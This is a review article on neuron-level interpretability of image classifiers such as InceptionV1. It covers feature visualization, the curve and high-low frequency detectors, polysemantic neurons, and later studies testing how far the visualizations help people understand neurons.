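# Individual neurons as units of interpretation in the Distill vision articles, 2017–2021

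## What a neuron is in an image classifier, and how its preferred image is made

Between 2017 and 2021 Chris Olah and colleagues, first at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, published articles in the online journal Distill about how image-recognition networks work internally. Such a network consists of thousands of small computing units called neurons. Training sets the strengths of all the connections between neurons automatically, so no engineer decides what a given neuron should do. Olah and colleagues asked whether a single neuron nevertheless detects some property of an image that a person could name, such as a curve, a patch of fur or a floppy ear. They argued that most neurons do, or failing that, that combinations of neurons do. They also published cases that did not fit.

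Much of the evidence in the Distill articles consists of pictures that a computer generates to make one chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. Other researchers have since disputed how much these pictures reveal, and have tested this on people and on the networks.

### The network and its neurons

Most of the articles study InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Christian Szegedy and colleagues published in 2015. It was trained on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and outputs a score for each of 1,000 classes, such as "Labrador retriever". A series of layers of neurons computes these scores from the pixels. Each neuron multiplies outputs of earlier neurons by its learned weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation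 is above zero.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that it applies the same detectors at every position in the image. A layer's activations therefore form a three-dimensional block of numbers, with two axes for horizontal and vertical position and a third for the different detectors, or channels. Strictly speaking, each cell of this block is a neuron. But all the cells in a channel use the same weights and so detect the same thing in different places, which is why "neuron" in the Distill articles usually means the whole channel. Each channel is identified by its layer and number, so "mixed4a, unit 143" is channel 143 in mixed4a, one of the middle layers.

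If a layer has 500 channels, its activations at any one position are 500 numbers, which can also be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space called activation space. Each neuron is one axis of this space. A direction in it is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case with all the weight on one axis. Whether the axes are more meaningful than other directions is an empirical question.

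### Feature visualization

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. Researchers call these dataset examples. The alternative is to make an image from scratch, an idea that Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009 and that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, developed into a practical method. Training a network changes its weights to suit the images. Feature visualization leaves the weights alone and changes the image. For channel $z$ of a layer whose grid has height $H$ and width $W$, the goal is the image

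$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} \; \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} a_{i,j,z}(x)$$

where $a_{i,j,z}(x)$ is the channel's activation at position $(i,j)$ when the input is $x$. In words, it is the image that gives the highest average activation across the channel.

The search starts from random noise. Because the network is differentiable, a computer can calculate for every pixel whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average activation. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeats. Most images in the 2017 article took 2,560 such steps. The same procedure works for a single cell, a whole layer or an output class. For classes, maximizing the raw score produced better pictures than maximizing the final probability, perhaps because the easiest way to raise one class's probability is often to lower the other classes' scores.

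In this bare form, however, the method fails because the image fills up with fine, meaningless patterns that the channel responds to strongly but that never occur in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought these patterns were closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. They did not fully understand what caused the patterns, but some operations that shrink the image between layers seemed to contribute by creating a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

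"Feature Visualization" combines two remedies for fine noise. The first is to disturb the image before every step by shifting it by up to 16 pixels, rescaling it by up to 5%, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and shifting it again by up to 8 pixels. Patterns that depend on exact pixel alignment lose their effect, while an ear remains recognizable after a small rotation. The second is to represent the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies (a Fourier parameterization) instead of a grid of pixels, with the frequencies scaled to equal energy and the colors decorrelated. This changes which direction is steepest, so the search tends to build up less fine noise, but the objective and the set of possible images stay the same. The paper leaves open whether the change only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different end points.

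Both remedies are constraints that people chose to get more natural-looking pictures, and "Feature Visualization" discusses the trade-off. Without any constraint, the result is an adversarial pattern. With a very strong one, such as a generative model trained on photographs, the result can look realistic, but a viewer can't tell which parts came from the neuron and which from the generative model. The article uses constraints between these extremes.

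*Feature Visualization* argues for using optimization rather than dataset examples alone, mainly because optimization separates what causes a neuron to fire from what merely accompanies the causes. Photographs that activate a floppy-ear neuron will nearly all contain a dog's head, and probably grass or a sofa as well, so they don't show whether the neuron responds to the ear, the head or the dog. Optimization pushes the image toward including a head only if a head raises the activation.

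A single optimized image has an obvious weakness, though, because it shows only one extreme case. A neuron may respond to several different-looking things, and dataset examples can reveal them, along with images that activate the neuron only moderately. To recover some of this variety, the authors generated several images at once and added a diversity term to the objective. For each image they computed a matrix of how strongly each pair of channels fires in the same places,

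$$G_{k,l} = \sum_{i,j} a_{i,j,k}\, a_{i,j,l}$$

which earlier work on artistic style transfer had used as a summary of an image's style. The diversity term is the negative of the similarity between these matrices, summed over all pairs of different images $m$ and $n$:

$$C = -\sum_{m}\sum_{n\neq m} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G^{(m)})\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G^{(n)})}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G^{(m)})\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G^{(n)})\rVert}$$

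Here "vec" means writing the matrix as one long list. Maximizing $C$ together with the activation favors images that excite the neuron in different styles.

For unit 143 of layer mixed4a, the plain optimized image has two eyes and downward curves, which suggests a detector for the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images have no eyes and one has upward curves, so fur texture becomes the better guess. The dataset examples broadly supported this guess and included a spoon with a color and texture close to dog fur. But the term can add irrelevant details, often eyes, to make the images differ. It also revealed neurons with no single theme, including one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

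### Neurons as a vocabulary

Four months later, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) used these pictures to explain individual classifications. They paired each neuron with its feature visualization and, for a given photograph, listed the neurons in order of activation. They called the result a semantic dictionary. It replaces "channel 143 has a high value" with a picture of fur. They preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that appear to differ slightly in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears.

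A dictionary shows what the network has detected in a photograph but leaves open which detections mattered for the answer. For that they turned to attribution, a family of methods for dividing up responsibility for an output. Their version multiplies a neuron's activation by the rate at which the output would rise if the activation rose:

$$\text{attribution of neuron } z = a_z \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{output}}{\partial a_z}$$

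For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, attribution indicates that a floppy-ear detector raised the "Labrador retriever" score. This is a linear approximation, and "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" acknowledges that no existing attribution method seemed quite right. It describes the approximation as most trustworthy between neighboring layers, where the relationship is close to linear.

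The greater difficulty was the number of neurons. One layer has hundreds of channels and, if each position counts separately, tens of thousands of neurons, far more than a person can take in. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues therefore flattened the block of activations into a table, with positions as rows and channels as columns, and applied non-negative matrix factorization. This method approximates a large table of positive numbers with a few components, each of which pairs a pattern of positions with a pattern of channels. Channels that fire together end up in one group, and a handful of groups can summarize a layer. The summary loses some detail, and the groups apply only to the photograph from which they came, so they must be computed again for each new image. Although the project was built around single neurons, the researchers had to combine them to give a readable account of even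 one classification.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" used GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", for unknown reasons. If GoogLeNet is unusual in this way, results on it might not carry over to other networks.

### Can people use the pictures?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people learn something true about a neuron from its feature visualization, which none of the above establishes. In each trial, a participant saw reference images for one InceptionV1 channel and then had to pick which of two new photographs activated it very strongly. The other photograph came from the opposite end of the channel's range. With synthetic reference images made by the 2017 method, participants were right 82% of the time, compared with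 50% for guessing. With photographs as references, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers came almost four seconds faster on average.

This first experiment had only ten participants. In a second one, with 23, the gap was wider, with 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs under the same presentation. Experts did no better than laypeople. In the Distill articles' favor, Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between hand-picked and randomly chosen channels, although critics had suspected that publications showed only the most presentable neurons.

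One could object that the task favors photographs because the question is also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people want to understand how a network treats natural images. This is reasonable, but their task does not address the argument about causes and correlates, because a person who matches dogs to dogs will often choose correctly without knowing whether the neuron responds to the ear or the head.

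In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested that argument. They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered part of each with a plain square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. Anyone who knows what causes the neuron to fire should do well at this. Crowd workers scored 60% with no reference images, 68% with synthetic ones, and 66% to 67% with the alternatives, which included ordinary dataset examples. Choosing the copy whose main object remained visible was enough to score about 63%. The squares had a fixed size and could not isolate every feature precisely, which limits how well anyone could do. Even so, if optimized images had the advantage that *Feature Visualization*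 attributed to them, this experiment should have shown it.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the question to more networks, with more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models. GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, was the smallest. The others were ResNet-50, an adversarially robust ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B with 89 million parameters, the vision transformer ViT-B, and versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained by the CLIP method on 400 million images. The task was again to choose between two photographs. With photographs as references, scores were around 80% for all nine models. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newer ConvNeXt and ViT were harder. Feature visualizations helped less than photographs for every model on which the researchers tried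 both. They did not test visualizations on the vision transformers because they found no sound way to make the images.

This lends some support to the 2018 remark about GoogLeNet, but not much, since most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. Scores depended more clearly on which photographs the test used. When the researchers repeated it for two of the models with photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top, scores fell steeply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic images. Evidently, people who can recognize the images that most activate a neuron know much less about how it responds to other images.

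Running such experiments on all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would take more than 200,000 human responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces an automated score that correlates well with the human results, so researchers can now survey whole networks.

### What happens inside the network

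Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested visualizations without human judges. They reasoned that if a visualization explains how a network handles natural images, the network should process it in much the same way as natural images. They made visualizations for the units in InceptionV1's last layer, each of which corresponds to one class, and fed them back into the network. At every layer, they compared the resulting activations with those that photographs of the same class produce. They scaled the similarity so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes.

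The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the first two thirds, a visualization of a cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of airplanes or pizza do. Geirhos and colleagues accepted that a visualization might differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges, but the differences extended into layers that respond to parts of objects. They concluded that feature visualization does not explain how the network processes natural images.

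That conclusion is somewhat broader than the experiment. The researchers reasonably chose last-layer units, because nobody disputes what those units should detect. But most of the Distill work is about neurons in the hidden layers, such as the curve detectors early in the network. An image optimized for one of these passes through far fewer layers, and the experiment doesn't settle whether it would show the same mismatch.

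A feature visualization approximates the input at which a neuron's activation is highest, and at best a second image shows where it is lowest. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing these two points and their values cannot guarantee a better prediction for other inputs than always guessing the halfway value. For any such function, there is another with the same two extremes that behaves very differently in between. Such guarantees exist only for extremely simple functions. The theorem describes the worst case, and neurons in trained networks may well be more predictable, since participants in the 2020 experiment did learn something from the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can manipulate its visualizations while barely changing how it handles photographs.

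They advised using feature visualization to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis, and always combining it with other methods, including dataset examples. They acknowledged that the Distill articles had already recommended such combinations. *Feature Visualization* warns in its conclusion that the technique alone will never give a fully satisfactory understanding, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* lists the checks behind its claims about GoogLeNet: optimizing without a generative model, inspecting images across the whole range of activations, and using diversity visualizations. The criticism therefore applies most to readers who take a single striking picture as proof. But the 2021 occlusion experiment also raises doubts about the combined approach, because the group that saw five photographs and four synthetic images together did no better than the groups that saw only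 one kind.

### Newer methods

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tried to improve these images. They used the 2017 method to make class visualizations for several later networks, then ran each network on its own images. ResNet-50 assigned only 21% of its images to the class they were optimized for. Their alternative adjusts the image until the activations in selected layers have the same statistical distribution as those from reference photographs, rather than maximizing activation. ResNet-50 classified 99.9% of the new images correctly, and participants in a 58-person study also described them more accurately. The reference photographs bring back the problem of correlates, since the grass behind an animal also affects the statistics. For neurons inside the network, the method counters this by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the target neuron.

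Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, find fault with both of the usual methods. Optimized images drift away from anything natural. Dataset examples chosen by a cut-off tend to cluster just above it, so that a small change in the cut-off can replace many of them and suggest a different meaning. They propose instead to draw images from the distribution

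$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is how probable an image is among natural images, $s(x)$ is the activation, and $\beta$ sets how strongly activation counts. A diffusion model, the type of system behind many image generators, supplies the natural images. They tested this on the vision model DINOv3, but the units they visualized were not neurons. They used features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) likewise extends visualization by optimization to image generators, and compares sparse-autoencoder features with raw layer activations as the thing to visualize.

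## Curve detectors, the most closely tested neurons

In March 2020, the researchers moved from techniques for picturing neurons to a general account of what networks consist of. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the Distill series Circuits with three claims. The first was that features are the basic units of a neural network and "correspond to directions" in a layer's activations. The researchers often found single neurons the most helpful directions to study, but they allowed for combinations because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. The second claim was that the weights connecting features form circuits, which people can also study and understand. The third, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

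Olah and colleagues called these claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The researchers thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might also prove wrong.

### Why curves

Researchers broadly agreed that the first layers of vision networks detect edges. They disagreed about later layers, where some reported detectors for ears, faces and cars and others suspected that networks respond mainly to texture. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, so a skeptic could more easily accept that a neuron detects them. Curves are also easy to draw in thousands of variations, and the curve detectors are only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers can trace their connections back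 to the input.

The neurons are ten channels in mixed3b, an early layer. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation. Later in 2020, the team published an article about these ten alone, which divided the statement that they detect curves into four claims:

- Causality: the curve itself makes the neuron fire, and not something that tends to accompany curves.
- Generality: the neuron responds to a wide variety of curves, largely regardless of radius, color, brightness and texture.
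- Purity: the neuron has no meaningful second function.
- Family: the ten neurons detect the same thing in different orientations, and together they cover all orientations.

*Zoom In* gives seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves, and presents them as a toolkit for testing any neuron. Four depend on showing images to the network and three on examining its weights.

### Evidence from images

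In feature visualization, optimizing an image to excite any of these neurons produces a curve, even with the diversity term. This is evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire, and that no other kind of image excites them equally strongly. But the method covers only the strongest responses, so a neuron could also fire weakly for something unrelated to curves. Critics have questioned how much the pictures reveal even about the strongest responses.

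Dataset examples show how a neuron responds across the rest of its activation range. The team studied one neuron, channel 379 of mixed3b ("3b:379"), across ImageNet. Its activation averages about −200 before negative values are set to zero, and it fires in only 11% of cases. The photographs that excite it most contain curves like the one in its feature visualization. Those that excite it weakly contain curves that are too flat or slightly rotated, and those that inhibit it most contain curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred orientation.

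Many of the dataset images that most strongly activate neuron 3b:379 show clocks, so these images alone can't rule out that it detects clocks. To find out which part of each image mattered, the researchers used attribution to identify the neurons in the previous layer that had made 3b:379 fire. A visualization of those neurons showed curves.

"Curve Detectors" also compared neuron 3b:379's activations with human judgment. Nick Cammarata, one of the authors, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each activated the neuron. He labeled them as curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, or curves in an opposing orientation. The sample included a fixed number of images from each band of activation, so that rare strong responses were well represented. The categories separated cleanly by activation, but many images that made the neuron fire had not looked like curves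 to him. Visualizing the previous layer's contributions to the neuron revealed subtle curves in many of these images. The article suggests that the neuron was better than a person at finding them. That is possible, but this evidence is weaker than the labels because it relies on the network's own activations to overrule the human labels. Labels from one author for one neuron are also limited evidence for a claim about ten neurons.

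The labels raised a further problem. Strong firings are so rare that, if every firing counts equally, most of what the neuron does is fire weakly at images without an obvious curve. The team argued for weighting each firing by its size, since a large activation has more influence on later layers. If $p(a)$ is the probability of activation $a$, the average activation is

$$\mathbb{E}[a] = \sum_a a\, p(a)$$

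and each level of activation contributes $a\,p(a)$ to it. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a neuron is silent for 890 image patches out of 1,000. For another 100 patches, none with a clear curve, it outputs 1, and for the remaining 10, all with clear curves, it outputs 30. Curves then account for only 9% of the firings. But the average activation is $(100 \times 1 + 10 \times 30)/1000 = 0.4$, and curves contribute 0.3 of that, or 75%.

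For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the expected activation. "Curve Detectors" treats this figure as conservative and attributes the remainder to labeling errors and to noisy images that cause misfires, though 45% is arguably a lot to attribute to error. Curves still account for the largest part of the neuron's expected activation, but the claim that it responds only to curves is less secure than the claim that curves cause it to fire.

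Drawings avoid the problem of context, because a drawn arc has no clock or other object around it. The team varied the orientation and curvature of drawn curves and recorded the response to each. The best ones raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Changing the color or filling in the shape made little difference, which supports generality. Straight edges produced a partial response within a narrow range of orientations, as one might expect, since a straight line is a curve with infinite radius. Angles produced a response when one side lined up with part of the preferred curve, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. These experiments can rule out only the alternatives that the team drew, so the neurons could still respond to some shape or texture that nobody tried.

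The last image-based argument uses tuning curves, a standard neuroscience tool that graphs how a neuron's response changes as one property of the stimulus changes. The researchers took photographs that excited one curve detector, rotated them gradually, and plotted the responses of all ten curve detectors together. As one neuron's response faded, the next one's rose. This is good evidence for the family claim, but by itself it doesn't show that the shared feature is a curve, because ten rotated detectors for any other lopsided shape would give the same kind of graph.

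### Evidence from the weights

The image experiments examine only the neuron's input and output. The other three arguments in *Zoom In* depend on how the network builds the detector and uses its output.

The main inputs to the curve detectors in mixed3b are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer before. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each earlier curve detector to each later one, with one weight for each relative position. If the two have similar orientations, the positive weights lie along an arc in the shape of the later detector's curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later detector therefore adds up evidence for smaller curves tangent to its own curve at each point along it. If the two have opposing orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve bending the wrong way suppresses the response. This fits the team's observation that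 curve detectors in the two preceding layers respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while those in mixed3b do not respond to them at all.

The same pattern of weights recurs from one detector to the next, rotated to match. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this symmetry with the formula

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

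Here $x$ is the image around some point, $f(x)$ is the list of ten curve activations there, and $g$ is a rotation by some number of tenths of a full turn. Rotating the image has the same effect as moving the ten numbers along the list. This holds only approximately in InceptionV1. The article illustrates the circuit with four detectors set 90 degrees apart, selected, by its own account, to make the pattern as simple as possible. The pattern is messier for other detectors.

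Reading the weights can reveal a second cause of firing that nobody thought to test with images, and the team found no sign of one. But *Zoom In* acknowledges that there are many smaller weights whose role the team did not understand. The article's diagrams also merge two successive computation steps into one and ignore an operation between them that sets negative values to zero.

The argument from use is based on the neurons that receive input from the curve detectors. These include detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and they combine the curves in the expected arrangements. A circle detector, for instance, needs curves in different orientations placed around a center. This makes it hard to dismiss the curve response as an accident with no role in the rest of the network. A later neuron could still use the same input for another purpose as well.

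The remaining argument comes from *Curve Circuits*, in which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the curve detectors in a small network. They set its weights by hand, using the principles they had found in InceptionV1, rather than training it. Edge detectors feed line detectors, line detectors feed small-curve detectors, and the line and small-curve detectors together feed the final curve detectors. The original circuit in InceptionV1 has roughly 50,000 weights. In tests with drawn curves, the handmade neurons approximated the responses of the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

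Building curve detectors by hand is probably the most demanding of the seven tests, since a wrong or badly incomplete theory would be unlikely to produce a working detector. The result shows that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, but not that the trained neurons do nothing else. The handmade detectors also lack the trained neurons' tolerance for changes in color and texture, so the reconstruction is missing whatever produces that tolerance in the trained network.

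Olah and colleagues concluded from the seven arguments together that curves cause these neurons to fire, that each neuron responds to its own orientations, and that any other cause must be rare or weak.

### Problems the authors reported

The drawn curves also showed that changes in orientation or curvature that a person can barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve Detectors" calls the neurons fragile and suggests that a search over all possible pixel changes would find worse cases. A neuron can evidently be a curve detector on average and still respond erratically to particular curves.

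The claim that the family spans all orientations is also only roughly true of the ten neurons. When the team plotted the responses of all ten around a circle, two large gaps appeared at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Other neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations partly fill these gaps, and researchers using sparse autoencoders later found additional curve detectors that are not single neurons.

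Curve detectors also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, an effect the Distill articles call combing but do not firmly explain. It might come from the spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces, or be a side effect of how the network builds the detectors.

In the next layer, it is harder to decide what counts as a curve detector. Unit 4a:406 appeared to respond to upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles, which was puzzling. Photographs suggested that it was better described as detecting the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. The authors gave this as an example of how subjective interpretation can be. It also shows that a plausible label can pass several tests and still be wrong, since a cup rim does contain a curve.

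The team expected to spend a week on the curve family and spent months. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 distinct neurons, according to Distill, so nobody could study them all this closely. The team replied that they had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and that a feature visualization and some dataset examples are usually enough for that. For curves, the months of work confirmed the first impression. But curves are unusually easy to recognize, and Zimmermann and colleagues later found that people shown such pictures are still poor at predicting a neuron's more moderate responses.

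### A less obvious feature

The method can also find features that people did not already have in mind. *Zoom In* gives an unexpected family of neurons as an example, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) examines it in detail. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a, the layer before the curve detectors, respond when one side of a small region contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. In photographs this often happens where an object in focus stands against a blurred background, as with the head feathers of a hummingbird or the metal lattice of a microphone. It can also happen without an object boundary, for example at the text of a watermark.

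The team tested these neurons much as it had tested the curve detectors. The researchers drew patterns with a different frequency on each side, then varied the orientation of the border and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle. The researchers also found two groups of earlier neurons in the weights, one responding to fine textures and the other to smooth ones. The fine-texture group excites each detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, and the smooth-texture group does the reverse. To check that the groups were real, the researchers tested each as a single unit on plain patterns. The responses varied with frequency and depended little on orientation.

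The next layer uses these detectors largely to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 neurons in that layer most strongly connected to the detectors, eight help detect boundaries of some kind. These eight mostly respond regardless of which side is more detailed, which makes sense if their purpose is to find where an object ends.

This is better evidence for the general claim than a second familiar shape would have been, because the researchers had to discover the feature before they could test it. Still, both families are in the early layers and involve simple patterns that a computer can draw. *Zoom In* extends the argument to a dog-head detector deeper in the network, which combines separate pathways for heads facing left and right. Drawing test images for that detector requires a three-dimensional model of a dog, and *Zoom In* acknowledges that some of its tests take a lot of effort.

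Two well-understood families show that meaningful neurons exist and that careful work can confirm them, but not how common such neurons are, because the researchers chose families that they could already describe. They sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into groups, but gave many of them only a few minutes of attention. Even in mixed3b, the curve detectors' own layer, they found many neurons that were too complicated to describe as simple shapes and not yet specific to any object.

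### Other networks and animal brains

Universality had the least support of the three claims, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence "anecdotal". They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and similar features in networks trained to recognize places instead of objects. They pointed out that a correlation between neurons in two networks would not show that they detect the same feature, because a fur detector and a dog detector would also tend to fire together. A proper test would need to establish what each neuron detects and then compare the circuits.

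The team partly compared high-low frequency detectors across models. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports them in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and the residual network, the weights again separated into a fine and a smooth component on opposite sides. The team had also planned an article comparing curve detectors across models, but Distill's list of the series does not include one.

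*Naturally Occurring Equivariance* adds a different kind of test. It describes a new network trained with half of its neurons forced to come in 16 rotated copies, without specifying what any of them should detect. The network classified images very badly, since nobody had tuned it, but it still learned curve detectors, along with boundary and fur detectors like those in InceptionV1. Because the constraint only required rotated copies, it doesn't explain why the network learned to detect curves.

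Independent evidence already existed for a related property. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (2018), Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair showed AlexNet 362 simple shapes from earlier experiments on V4, an area in the middle of the primate visual system. Many V4 neurons respond to a particular curvature at a particular position on an object's outline. They fitted each AlexNet unit's responses with the model neuroscientists use for V4, which has a bell-shaped preference for curvature and another for position. The model fitted many units about as well as it fits good examples of V4 neurons. One unit, in the second convolutional layer, responded most to shapes with a sharp point at the upper left, and its correlation with the model was 0.78. In an untrained network, only 14% of units had correlations above 0.5, so the architecture alone does not produce the effect.

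Pospisil and colleagues began with all 22,096 distinct units and excluded only those whose responses were too sparse or too dense to compare with V4, which avoids the worry that researchers test only the neurons they like. However, a correlation of 0.78 leaves about 40% of the variation in the responses unexplained. A preference for a bend at one place on an outline is also not quite the same as the feature the Distill team described.

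*Zoom In* set a harder standard for universality. It said that finding a feature in an artificial network first and then discovering it in an animal would be extremely strong evidence. Some neuroscientists had suggested to the team that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported something close to this in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They recorded thousands of neurons in the first cortical area for vision while mice looked at photographs, and trained a network to predict each neuron's responses. They used the network to generate 20 images per neuron that were as different from each other as possible but were all predicted to excite it strongly. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded at about 75% of the level that their single best image produced,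 compared with a predicted 85%.

For many neurons, the images had two parts, one that always contained the same pattern and one that could contain any portion of a certain texture. In about 77% of a random sample of 1,200 neurons, the texture had finer detail (higher spatial frequency) than the fixed pattern. The researchers also ran the model on artificial scenes made of striped patterns. Almost all of the neurons responded most to scenes containing a boundary, more often one where the fineness of the stripes changed than one where only their direction did. Ding and colleagues write that the arrangement "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks.

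Ding and colleagues were not looking for such detectors, which makes the resemblance more convincing. But the match is only partial, because the Distill description does not include tolerance for shifts in only one half of the image. The tests with striped scenes measured the model's predictions, not responses in the mice, and the model is itself a convolutional network. Ding and colleagues studied only mice, and they note that the same visual area is organized differently in some respects in monkeys and other primates.

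## The cat-and-car neuron, and features spread over many neurons

Curve detectors are the clearest example of neurons with one meaning, and the best-known counterexample is 4e:55, unit 55 of mixed4e, a later layer of InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues reported that this neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They found no subtle property that cats and cars share. The feature visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things. They called such neurons polysemantic. A neuron that responds to dog heads facing either left or right is not polysemantic, because both are views of the same thing.

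The team had already found 4e:55 in 2017 by using the diversity term. *Feature Visualization* concluded from such examples that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks. The doubt about neurons so appeared in the first of the Distill articles, before the detailed work on curves. The 2020 article also changed the neuron's label, dropping the foxes in the 2017 caption and adding cat legs.

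### Neurons against random directions

Single neurons can be misleading, but they might still be more meaningful than arbitrary combinations of neurons, because the step that sets negative totals to zero acts on each neuron, or axis of activation space, separately. Without that step, one could rotate the axes of a layer, reverse the rotation in the next layer's weights, and have an equivalent network of the same kind.

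Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that the images that most activated a random direction had as much in common as those that most activated a single unit. They found this in both a network for handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, using images that the networks had not seen in training. One random direction, for example, responded most to digits with a loop at the lower left. But the researchers looked at only a few top images per direction, and such images can look alike even if those that activate the direction more weakly have no common theme.

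Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this visual judgment with a measurement. They assembled photographs in which people had marked the regions showing each of about 1,200 concepts, such as "lamp", "leg" or "striped". For each unit, they marked the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with the labeled regions:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both the unit's regions and the concept's regions}}{\text{area in either}}$$

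A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. The researchers then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, making each new axis a random mixture of the old ones. Because the next layer can reverse the rotation, no information is lost and the network classifies exactly as before. Yet the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. This version of AlexNet was trained to classify scenes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also reports a significant drop for a version trained on ImageNet.

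This is much better evidence than a comparison of top images, but it doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. The method keeps only the best match, so a neuron like 4e:55 could count as a cat detector, and the threshold of 4% overlap is low. The result also depends on the list of concepts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, compared similar automatic labels with their own. Many apparent curve and boundary detectors in mixed3b had automatic labels for objects that such an early layer could hardly detect. One unit's best match was "cat", though it seemed to detect whiskers pointing left.

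The Distill team's experience fell between the two results. In 2017 they found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons. They could also build useful directions by hand. For instance, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a direction whose visualization was a black-and-white mosaic. But they had "almost no clue" how to find meaningful directions in general, which was a practical reason to continue with neurons.

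### How many neurons the team understood

In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. If early vision means the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers, as it does in the team's overview article, about 845 of the 3,000 are in those layers. The remaining 2,155 or so would be about 24% of the neurons in later layers.

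The other 7,000 neurons are not necessarily polysemantic, since the team may not have studied them closely. But the count does not come close to showing that the typical neuron is understandable. *Zoom In* had proposed that it is, while allowing that some features are directions other than single neurons. The slides also don't define what it takes to understand a neuron "quite well". Olah's open questions included the extent of polysemanticity and whether there are "hidden features" that researchers never notice because each is only a small part of many neurons.

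### Removing selective neurons

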